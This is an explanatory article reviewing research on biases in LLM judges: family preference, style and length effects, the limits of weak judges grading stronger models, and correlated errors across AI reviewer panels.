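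Suppose a startup has GPT write 50,000 sample answers and trains a small chatbot on them. It then asks GPT to compare this chatbot with a second version trained on human-written answers. The first version has picked up GPT's phrasing and structure, so GPT may rate it higher even if both versions solve the same number of problems. The startup would then conclude that GPT's data made its chatbot smarter, when the data may only have made it sound more like GPT.

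The result on predictability suggests how this bias would work, since a model that learned from the judge's writing will tend to write text the judge can easily predict. Among the image-reading judges, LLaVA-1.5 favored its successors, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* attributes this to how much of its training process they inherited.

A rule against judges from a contestant's own company won't exclude these judges. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's output, for example, a Claude judge could still grade it. Developers don't always disclose where their training data came from, so an evaluator may have no list of relationships to check.

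The formula from the four-family experiment partly solves this problem, because g(j, c) can be calculated for every judge and contestant, whether or not they are officially related. An unusually high value for one pair would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove leakage, because two companies can arrive at a similar style independently. The method would also miss the case in which one popular model helped to train nearly all the contestants, since a judge that favors them all equally wouldn't produce an unusually high value for any one pair.

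### Mixed panels and replacement judges

The usual response to family preference is to use a panel of judges from several families. *Play Favorites* recommends this when there are no human scores, and it does reduce the bias. If the 6.7-point average applied, having one judge in four from a contestant's family would add about 1.7 points to the contestant's score. That is still more than the median gap on the AlpacaEval snapshot, and a contestant from a company with no judge on the panel would not get this boost.

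Giving every contestant one judge from its own family doesn't fully remove the bias, because some judges favor their own family more than others do. In the four-family experiment, Llama's answers score 5.0 points higher than Gemma's when each is scored only by judges from outside its family. Llama's lead shrinks to 3.7 points when all four judges are included, because Gemma's related judge is more biased than Llama's.

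The choice of panel can also change who wins. A panel in which one judge was related to one candidate reached a different result from a panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't explain all of these changes. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the full panel 58.3% of the time, mostly because it so often picked the first answer.

Evaluators can also exclude or replace related judges. Auto-Arena excludes any judge related to either candidate, which is fair in a head-to-head comparison because the same panel still judges both candidates. Excluding judges is riskier when they score one model at a time, as in AURA-Eval. If an evaluator replaces the Claude judge only for Claude models, a different panel scores those models than scores the other contestants, and a stricter or more lenient replacement would shift their scores for reasons unrelated to family. Using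 the replacement for every contestant avoids this, but costs more and can introduce a judge that is related to other contestants.

Another option is to have a second model check the first one's verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) inserted misleading cues into prompts, including appeals to authority. When the prompt contained an appeal to authority, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on factual questions was 66.5%, and adding a second Qwen model as a checker raised it only to 74.0%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four biases tested, but no checker was best on all four.

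### Google's audit method

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing judge models (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). Google warns that judges may overrate models from their own family, but evaluators can miss this if they apply its checks only to the overall results.

The evaluator first checks consistency by having the judge score the same output several times. Large differences between the scores suggest that the instructions are too vague. This is a sensible check on reliability, but a judge that always gave models from its own family an extra half point would still pass.

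Google also recommends comparing the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. One common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is how often the judge and the expert agree and C is how often they would agree by chance. If 90% of the answers in a test are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time. But C is also 90%, so kappa is zero, which correctly shows that the judge isn't distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

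Kappa can still be high when all of a judge's mistakes favor its own family. Suppose four families, including the judge's, supply 100 answers each, and half of each family's answers are good. The judge's only mistakes are approving 20 of the 50 bad answers from its own family. It agrees with the expert on 380 of 400 answers, or 95%, and since chance agreement (C) is 50%, kappa is 0.90. Yet the judge has approved 70% of its own family's answers and only 50% of the other families' answers.

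Correcting for chance can also make high agreement look low when nearly all the answers are good. The three human raters in *Play Favorites* all gave the same score 81% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a related chance-corrected measure, averaged only 0.28.

The last part of the method is to use more than one judge. Google suggests giving each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the other scores. It also suggests having at least two different models judge the same output and checking whether they disagree. But two Qwen judges may agree because they share a preference, and a Qwen judge that scores only accuracy can still be too generous to Qwen models.

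Evaluators can fill much of this gap by breaking down the same results by family. In the kappa example, separate approval rates for each family would have exposed the problem immediately. Awuni and colleagues also recommend reporting how often verdicts reverse when the order of the answers changes, and how the results change with the panel's makeup. If removing one family's judges reverses the order of the top two models, the evaluator doesn't have enough evidence to name a winner.

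## When a well-written answer beats a correct one

Judges from every model family probably prefer long, well-organized and confident writing. Breaking results down by family won't reveal this preference if all the judges share it. Better models often write this way, so favoring it is style bias only when the higher scores don't reflect correctness.

### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues studied this problem in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) using Arena-Hard, a test in which the judge compares each candidate's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters had implausibly ranked above a version of GPT-4 there.

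The researchers rewrote the instructions so that the judge still gave an overall verdict but also compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They didn't specify how much each criterion should count. They then measured how closely the candidates' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaging over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
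|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. The judge assessed all the criteria in the same reply, so it may have picked a winner for other reasons and then credited that answer with better style. The correctness score is also only the judge's opinion, so a correlation of 0.881 would fit either a judge that rewards correctness or one that assumes well-written answers are correct.

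A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers themselves. The researchers took the highest-scoring small model's answers and made one important fact in each wrong, for instance by changing "always" to "never". They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the original answers in other ways without changing the factual claims.

| Change to the answers | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
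| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

If the original answers won 40% of their comparisons, the versions with errors would still win about 35%, and the sarcastic versions would win less than 2%. The shortened answers lost most of their score even though conciseness was one of the five criteria.

The changes weren't equally severe, since the sarcasm affected every sentence and the error affected only one fact. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is a fairly weak model, so it may have missed many of the errors rather than noticing them and not penalizing them enough. The ranking is less reliable either way, but the judge needs a reference answer if it misses errors and different instructions if it notices them but penalizes them too little.

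### Higher judge scores and lower test scores

To compare the judge's preferences with ground truth, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into one benchmark with 152,380 items. They ran it on Llama models that had been trained to answer questions using different public datasets. Some had also gone through preference optimization, a later stage of training. The table shows results for two of the datasets, Tulu and Magpie.

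| Training | Judge's score | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tulu and preference optimization | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie and preference optimization | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |

After preference optimization, the Magpie model's score from the judge was more than three times the Tulu model's, but the Magpie model did worse on all three kinds of test. The optimization more than doubled the Magpie model's score while slightly reducing its knowledge. But it also made the model safer, so the change the judge rewarded was partly a real improvement.

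The researchers' conclusion that judges' preferences don't correlate with measured knowledge, safety and instruction following is too strong as a general claim. They also compared eight leading models and found that Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated more strongly with both, at 0.68 and 0.65. But with only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

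The 12-model peer ranking found much higher correlations, around 0.9, between blind grades and accuracy. Its judges graded answers to the same questions used to measure accuracy, and could answer most of them correctly themselves. Arena-Hard's judge, by contrast, compares open-ended answers, and a model that writes good ones may still do badly on a multiple-choice exam. Judges' scores therefore seem to track correctness much better when the questions have definite answers that the judge knows.

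### Do judges still reward length?

Length is the easiest part of style to measure, but two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it affects judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues had 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compare pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths was below 0.011 for every judge. They concluded that length had become a much smaller practical concern, but cautioned that they had used only one set of instructions and had turned off or limited the judges' reasoning.

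Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found that 10 of 12 judge models still favored longer answers more than people did. Human annotators and the judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Yoruba, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Averaged over languages and criteria, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. When the annotator rated a pair as a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

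The two studies define length bias differently. Norman and colleagues measured whether longer answers win more often, while Mikhailov and colleagues measured whether they win more often than people think they should. A simple formula puts the figures on the same scale. If the longer answer is equally likely to come first or second, and p is how often the judge picks it, the correlation between which answer is longer and which one wins is

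r = 2p − 1

Judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, and people did so 60.2% of the time, which corresponds to 0.20. A correlation of 0.011 corresponds to only 50.6%. Norman and colleagues used the size of the length difference, not just which answer was longer. That would usually lower the correlation somewhat, but not normally from 0.20 to 0.01.

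At face value, the study's judges barely favored longer answers. Whether that counts as unbiased depends on how often people prefer the longer answer, and the study has no human figure for comparison. If people would have picked the longer MT-Bench answers 60% of the time, for example, these judges favored longer answers too little.

The conflict can't come only from the choice of judges, because four models were in both studies.

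| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Preference for longer answers, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0103 | +11.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +9.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | +6.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +2.8 points |

Both results could be true, since the studies used different answers, languages and instructions. But the MT-Bench correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, even if length had no effect, and all 21 values are smaller than that. The judges saw the same answers and often agreed, so this isn't impossible, but someone should repeat the measurement before evaluators stop worrying about length.

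The other study has its own weaknesses. Only one person labeled each pair, although a colleague or supervisor reviewed the label, so a "tie" is mostly one person's opinion. For overall quality, judges and people favored the longer answer about equally when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favored it 9.1 points more than people did. This is consistent with length bias, but longer answers also tend to contain more information, and Mikhailov and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effects of length and content.

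The bias also does not appear everywhere. In Hindi, people chose the longer answer 77% of the time, and judges chose it slightly less often. In English, GPT-5 chose the longer answer 4.4 percentage points less often than people did. All 12 judges date from 2025 or earlier, so it is still unclear whether the strongest current models have the bias.

### What judges notice and what they reward

A judge that picks the longer answer may favor detail or depth, which usually take more words, rather than length itself. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what judges detect in an answer from how much weight they give it. They had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes, including assertiveness, depth, elaboration and factual accuracy. For each attribute, the judge only had to pick the answer that had more of it.

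The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts each judge's overall choice from its answers about the attributes:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge finds more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it finds more in answer B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. Each w is the attribute's weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that b is zero and depth has a weight of 0.8. If A is deeper and the answers are otherwise equal, the judge picks A with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. The fitted formulas predicted about 82% of the judges' choices.

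The correctness of the final answer, factual accuracy and the quality of the strategy were all among the quarter of attributes that these judges weighted most heavily. But when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the average attribute and 50% for guessing. A judge can therefore give accuracy a large weight and still choose the wrong answer if it misjudges which answer is accurate. If it judges accuracy by how knowledgeable an answer sounds, style affects the verdict through the correctness score.

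Judges also weigh qualities differently. Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness, and the newer Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness. In one comparison of two home-workout plans, all 19 judges rated the second plan more specific, and the 18 that answered consistently rated the first more insightful. But the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which plan was better. Changing the judge can therefore change which rival wins, even if both judges rate the answers' qualities the same way.

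The weights need careful reading because many of the attributes overlap. A deep answer is usually also detailed and elaborate, so the formula may give most of the weight to one of these attributes when another influences the judge just as much. The researchers also stress that the weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal workings.

Some of these traits can be signs of real quality. One question in the study asked why the second batch of pancakes browns faster. The short answer was that the pan was already hot, while the longer one also covered leftover batter or oil and the type of pan. All 21 judges found more explanatory depth in the longer answer, which was also the better one according to the benchmark that supplied the question.

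Verbosity isn't a dependable sign of a better answer. Preferred answers tended to be more verbose in the Nectar dataset, where a language model chose them, but less verbose in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels came from benchmarks. The datasets contain different questions, so this difference doesn't prove that the model choosing answers for Nectar was biased.

Assertiveness is probably the least useful of these traits for comparing rivals. If a model sounds more certain when it is more likely to be right, its tone helps a reader decide which of its answers to trust. But two models can differ in tone only because their makers trained them to write differently. A judge that prefers the more assertive one would then be rewarding a writing style, even if the other model is right just as often.

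Cao and colleagues partly corrected the judges' priorities by keeping each judge's answers about the attributes and learning new weights from labeled examples. Agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5% to 72.0%. But many of the labels were human or AI preferences, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the judges picked more correct answers.

### Three failed judgments with high marks

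A Polish law exam gives the clearest example of a judge model approving work that experts rejected. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, take the exam for membership of the National Appeal Chamber. The Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts. In the practical part, candidates read a case, have two hours to write a judgment, and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. The models could search the law and earlier rulings, but human candidates had to rely on their own knowledge.

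The official examining committee graded the three judgments. The researchers then gave them to GPT-4o, along with the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Candidate | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's score for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's score for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
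| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

All three models failed, but they would have passed comfortably under GPT-4o's grading. Its scores also reduced the 29-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Bielik to three points and put Claude ahead of GPT-4.1. The reversal of the top two means little, since it depends on a two-point difference in one grading of one case.

The committee found serious faults in the judgments. Bielik's was dated before the appeal it decided and read more like an outline than a ruling. Claude wrote more than 3,500 words, contradicted itself and cited articles of law that don't exist. GPT-4.1 confused a company's offer with its supporting documents, discussed a legal problem that wasn't in the case and relied on irrelevant rulings.

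GPT-4.1's text nevertheless looked professional. The committee members admitted that the judgments had at first seemed legally valid to them too, and warned that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Legal style is persuasive partly because people who write in it usually have legal training. A language model can learn the style from thousands of rulings without learning to apply the law. A reference to a nonexistent article looks just like a real one, so a reader has to look it up to find the mistake.

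Karp and colleagues say that GPT-4o's feedback concentrated on surface features. That plausibly explains GPT-4.1's high score, but it explains Bielik's less convincingly. The committee gave Bielik only 3 points out of 10 for language because its judgment used no legal terminology and was too terse to follow. GPT-4o gave it 8 for language and 85 overall. Length can't explain Bielik's high score either, because Claude's long judgment scored only five points more. GPT-4o seems to have missed bad style as well as bad law, so it may have been far too generous or unable to assess legal work.

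The study is small, with three judgments and one judge model from 2024, but it shows that a judge model can fail to use a correct analysis in its prompt. GPT-4o was given the right legal reasoning and still gave nearly full marks for legal provisions to work that the committee thought deserved none.

### When one rival writes more

Suppose people consider two rivals equally good, but one writes answers at least twice as long. If a judge shows the 9.1-percentage-point excess that Mikhailov and colleagues found for such pairs, the longer writer will win 59.1% of comparisons instead of 50%, a lead of about 64 Elo points. If people's preferences gave the terser rival a 50-point lead, the judge's would put it about 14 points behind. This is a rough estimate, because the excess varies between judges and most pairs of answers don't differ that much in length.

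Using more judges won't necessarily help. On 8.9% of comparisons in the *PRIMEAPE* study, the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the human verdict. Their majority vote did no better than the best single judge.

Checking whether a judge's explanation makes sense is not much of a safeguard either. People read a sample of the judges' written reasons without seeing the answers. When a verdict conflicted with the human label, the reasons clearly supported the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human label only 2%.

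In the same study, scoring one criterion at a time, as Google suggests, barely changed the judges' average agreement with people. When the judges also had to give reasons, scoring the criteria separately lowered agreement for all 12.

Matching the length of the answers is more promising, because the judges' excess preference disappeared when the lengths were similar. The 12-model study approximated this by limiting every answer to 200 words, although a strict limit can handicap a model on questions that need a long explanation. Evaluators can also plant errors, as *Style Outweighs Substance* did. If the longer answer still wins after they make its main claim false, the judge either didn't detect the error or gave it too little weight.

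There is less direct evidence about the effect of confidence. An evaluator could measure it by writing hedged and assertive versions of the same answer and having the judge compare each with the rival's answer. Since both versions would state the same facts, any change in the win rate would come from tone. The test would need to include wrong answers as well as correct ones, because rewarding assertiveness does the most harm when the more confident model is wrong.

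## Judging a model on problems the judge cannot solve

A judge may reward good writing because it can't identify the right answer. In the 12-model study, blind peer scores tracked accuracy closely, but the judges could solve most of the test questions. People often want to compare models on harder problems, and a judge may fail to recognize a more capable rival on the ones it would get wrong.

### Two answers from one model

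In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested judges on difficult questions with known answers, including college exam questions, logic puzzles, and problems from math and programming contests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked the answers automatically. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and for each one they paired a correct answer with a wrong one. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding.

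GPT-4o wrote both answers, so length and house style reveal little about which is correct, and a judge has no reason to favor one author over the other. The mistakes also tend to be subtle, since GPT-4o could give either answer. The researchers removed answers that the automatic check had rejected only for their formatting, a flaw a judge could have spotted without understanding the problem.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders. It got credit if it picked the correct answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when it first had to write its own answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% with the second prompt. The best judge of 2024 was o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, with 75.4%.

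Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's first score as no better than guessing, which is a little harsh. A judge that flipped a coin each time would pick the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always picked the answer shown first would score zero. The scores therefore measure consistency as well as correctness.

### The scores in 2026

Norman and colleagues gave the same 350 pairs to 21 judges in March and April 2026. They took one verdict per pair and reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Guessing between two answers is right about half the time, so the formula becomes

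κ ≈ (A − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2A − 1

where A is how often the judge is right. GPT-4o was right on 66.7% of the pairs, which gives about 0.33. Its published kappa is slightly lower, at 0.309, because its chance agreement was a little above one half.

| Judge | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.283 | 0.465 |
| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
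| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.457 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.720 | 0.461 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.489 |

OpenAI's models improved a lot on JudgeBench in two years, and GPT-5.4 judged about 81% of the pairs correctly. Kimi K2.5 judged 86% correctly but came fourth, behind Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of these scores are probably too low, because Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, to keep the comparison even. The much smaller gpt-oss-120b, which kept its reasoning, beat GPT-5.4 with a kappa of 0.687. Tan and colleagues also found that reasoning helps. The score of o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, rose from 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.9% at its highest.

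The same progress barely shows on MT-Bench, where GPT-5.4 scored only 0.006 higher than GPT-4o. A verdict on MT-Bench is correct if it matches a human expert's preference, and experts often disagree. Once a judge predicts their preferences about as well as another expert would, getting better at math can't raise its score much. All 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. An evaluator who chose a judge by its MT-Bench score would prefer Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5.4, although Llama came second to last on JudgeBench.

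The MT-Bench kappas also look low given GPT-5.4's 83.6% raw agreement with the experts. Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation, can't explain the whole gap. With three equally likely verdicts (either answer or a tie), chance agreement is one third, and 83.6% would give a kappa of 0.75 instead of 0.457. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the expert called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so most of the gap probably comes from ties.

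High scores on JudgeBench don't show whether a judge can recognize a better model. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in the original set, and it is much weaker than a judge like Claude Opus 4.6. Judges do worse near the limit of their own ability. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions it got right only some of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the original pairs but 44.8% on these, while GPT-4o's score barely changed (56.6% and 53.9%). Opus 4.6 would probably also find a set built from its own answers much harder.

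Unstable verdicts can be a sign that the problems are too hard for the judge. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4o mini's verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs. It changed Opus 4.6's verdict on 4% and 2%, respectively.

### How the weaker model can win

Suppose a judge grades by solving each problem itself and marking every different answer wrong. It is right on 70% of the problems. It grades two candidates, both better than itself:

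- A stranger, which is right on 90% of the problems. Its errors are independent of the judge's, and it never gives the same wrong answer.
- A similar model, which is right on 75%. It is right together with the judge on 63% of the problems and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 12%.

A candidate's score from this judge is

S = P(both are right) + P(both give the same wrong answer)

| | Stranger | Similar model |
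|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Right together with the judge | 63% | 63% |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 0% | 12% |
| Score from the judge | 63% | 75% |

The stranger's score of 63% is the judge's accuracy multiplied by the stranger's (0.70 × 0.90). The stranger is 15 points more accurate than the similar model, but the judge gives it a score 12 points lower. The judge marks 37% of the stranger's answers wrong, and 27 of those 37 points are correct answers to problems that the judge got wrong itself.

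Under this kind of grading, a perfect model would score 70%, the same as the judge's accuracy, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100%. The judge's verdicts can be wrong only on problems it got wrong, so a model's score can differ from its true accuracy by at most the judge's error rate. That limit is 30 points here and would be 5 points for a judge that is right on 95% of problems.

Real judges are usually less rigid than this, since a good solution can change their verdict. Let v be the fraction of correct answers the judge accepts when its own answer is wrong. If it rejects every wrong answer that differs from its own, the stranger scores 63 + 27v and the similar model scores 75 + 12v, so the stranger wins only if v is above 0.8. In the math test by Chen, Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B chose a rival's correct solution over its own wrong one only 14% of the time. Stronger models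 may well do better, but 80% is a high threshold.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The example depends on models sharing mistakes, and they often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong options at random on four-option questions would match a third of the time. In the example, the judge and the similar model are both wrong on 18% of the problems and give the same wrong answer on two thirds of those (12% of all problems), which is close to the 60% observed.

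The researchers also found that larger and more accurate models make especially similar errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. When the researchers tested how this affects judging, models overrated candidates weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, as in the example.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found more shared errors among accurate frontier judges than in its panel as a whole. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the calculation ignored those shared errors. Even judges of quite different kinds can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialized grading model. The study couldn't determine why. Possible causes include shared training and human raters following conventions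 that weren't in the instructions.

Many shared failures can also be explained more simply, because some questions are hard for all models. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, measured agreement between models on 27,842 questions. Median agreement was 0.498 after correcting for chance, but after adjusting for each question's difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, effectively zero. In a newer panel of ten models, a small dependence between families remained.

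This is good evidence against assuming that models fail together because they have the same hidden flaw. But it doesn't rescue the ranking. Suppose difficulty explains everything, so both candidates fail only on problems that the judge also fails, and each matches the judge's wrong answer 60% of the time. Each candidate gets 70 points for the problems the judge solved, plus 60% of its own error rate:

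- Stronger model: 70 + 0.6 × 10 = 76
- Weaker model: 70 + 0.6 × 25 = 85

The weaker model wins again, this time because it makes more mistakes. Choosing a judge from another company may not help. Zinner found that groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them, although Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors.

### AutoBench and Gemini 3 Pro

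The judges in AutoBench (2025) may have undervalued a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. It placed third, 0.10 points behind GPT-5.1 on a five-point scale, despite strong results on other benchmarks. The AutoBench team suggests that weaker judges struggle to notice the subtleties of more advanced models. To save money, the team had left out the most expensive judges and used models ranging from small ones such as Phi-4 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the weakest judges brought the top models' scores slightly closer to their results on other benchmarks.

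This is the team's interpretation, and they doubt that better judges would close the whole gap. The explanation is also incomplete because GPT-5.1 was more advanced than these judges too. If the judges undervalue strong models, something else must explain why they undervalued Gemini more. The two models were almost level in math (4.30 for Gemini and 4.29 for GPT-5.1) and in creative writing (4.46 and 4.45). GPT-5.1 had a clearer lead in logic, where it may actually have been better.

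### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding more judges and letting them talk can get around a single judge's limits. It used scientific peer review, where reviewers assess a paper, read the authors' reply, discuss the paper and advise an area chair, who decides whether to accept it. As many as eight models from different families were given 1,404 past submissions to six machine learning conferences. The models were judging research papers rather than rivals, but the task is similar in that no answer key exists and a reviewer can easily miss a flaw it doesn't understand.

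Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, and Kimi K3 did best. But eight models together were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. All eight reviews combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The researchers tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgments independent again while also improving the panel's scores.

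Nine models also played the area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected after they read the AI reviews, but most rejected it after they read the human reviews. Part of the difference between the two rates is unsurprising, because the real area chairs had read the human reviews before deciding.

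Human ratings of a paper's quality can also be wrong. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. An AI reviewer that disagrees with people may therefore be right, but models get no credit in the main count of missed weaknesses for problems that only they noticed.

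Even if each AI review were better than a human one, additional AI reviews of the same paper could add little to the first. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews for another machine learning conference and found that AI reviewers agreed too much, both on the same paper and across different papers. It also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its AI review scores, so the reviewers may be agreeing partly about style.

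The safest way to run a panel that compares rival models is to record each judge's verdict before it sees the others'. If the judges then discuss the answers and all agree, the evaluator can check whether a judge found an error or the minority just adopted the majority's verdict.

### When checking is easier than solving

A judge can grade answers to some problems it can't solve. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. But if the problem is to count something and the answer is just a number, the judge has to do the counting itself to check it.

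Tan and colleagues compared how well four models solved the JudgeBench problems with how well they judged the answers. Overall, the two scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. But the types of problem differed:

| Model and subject | Problems solved | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, math | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, math | 60.7% | 66.1% |
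| GPT-4o, coding | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 88.1% | 64.3% |

In math, all four models were better at judging than solving, probably because a written solution shows its steps and a judge can look for the one that fails. In coding, all four were worse at judging than solving, even though a judge can sometimes pick the right program by luck and a random guess will almost never solve a contest problem. It is hard to predict what a program will do on unusual inputs just by reading it, but a judge can avoid having to do this by running both programs on a good set of tests.

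Special training may also help a weaker model judge a stronger one. A *reward model* is trained to score answers, usually from examples of which answers people preferred. One based on the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3% when judging GPT-4o's answers, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and 56.6% for GPT-4o itself. However, the comparison favors the reward model because it scores each answer separately, so it can't lose credit by changing its verdict when the order of the answers changes.

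A judge's ability to solve the problem still matters a great deal. *IA como juez* (Blanco, 2026) describes a small experiment in which one person tested ten cheap or mid-sized models on 90 questions, using a program to calculate the correct answers. Models that solved more questions were also better judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Together, the ten judges approved 160 of 400 wrong answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5 approved 5% of the wrong answers they saw, while GPT-5.4 mini, which had solved 53% of the questions, approved 90%.

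Even a judge that can solve a problem may not check an answer carefully. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved all 90 questions. The experimenter took one of its correct solutions to a counting problem and changed the result from 502 to 503 throughout. Gemini approved the altered solution with 100% confidence. GLM-5 caught the mistake by redoing the last line of arithmetic, 562 − 61 + 1.

A reference answer makes this kind of checking much easier because the judge only has to compare two results. In the same experiment, a judge approved 4 of 40 wrong answers without a reference and none with one. That difference could be due to chance, but a reference should help most on problems that the judge can't solve. In the worked example, a correct answer key would restore the true scores of 90% and 75%.

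The reference has to be correct, though. If another model writes it and gets a problem wrong, a candidate that solves the problem correctly will lose credit. Long answers are also harder than numbers to compare with a reference, as GPT-4o's grading of the Polish law exam showed.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by choosing tasks whose results a program can check, such as fixing a bug so that a failing test passes. This works even when the candidates are far more capable than any available judge. It works less well for legal advice or scientific research, where an expert may need days to find a mistake.
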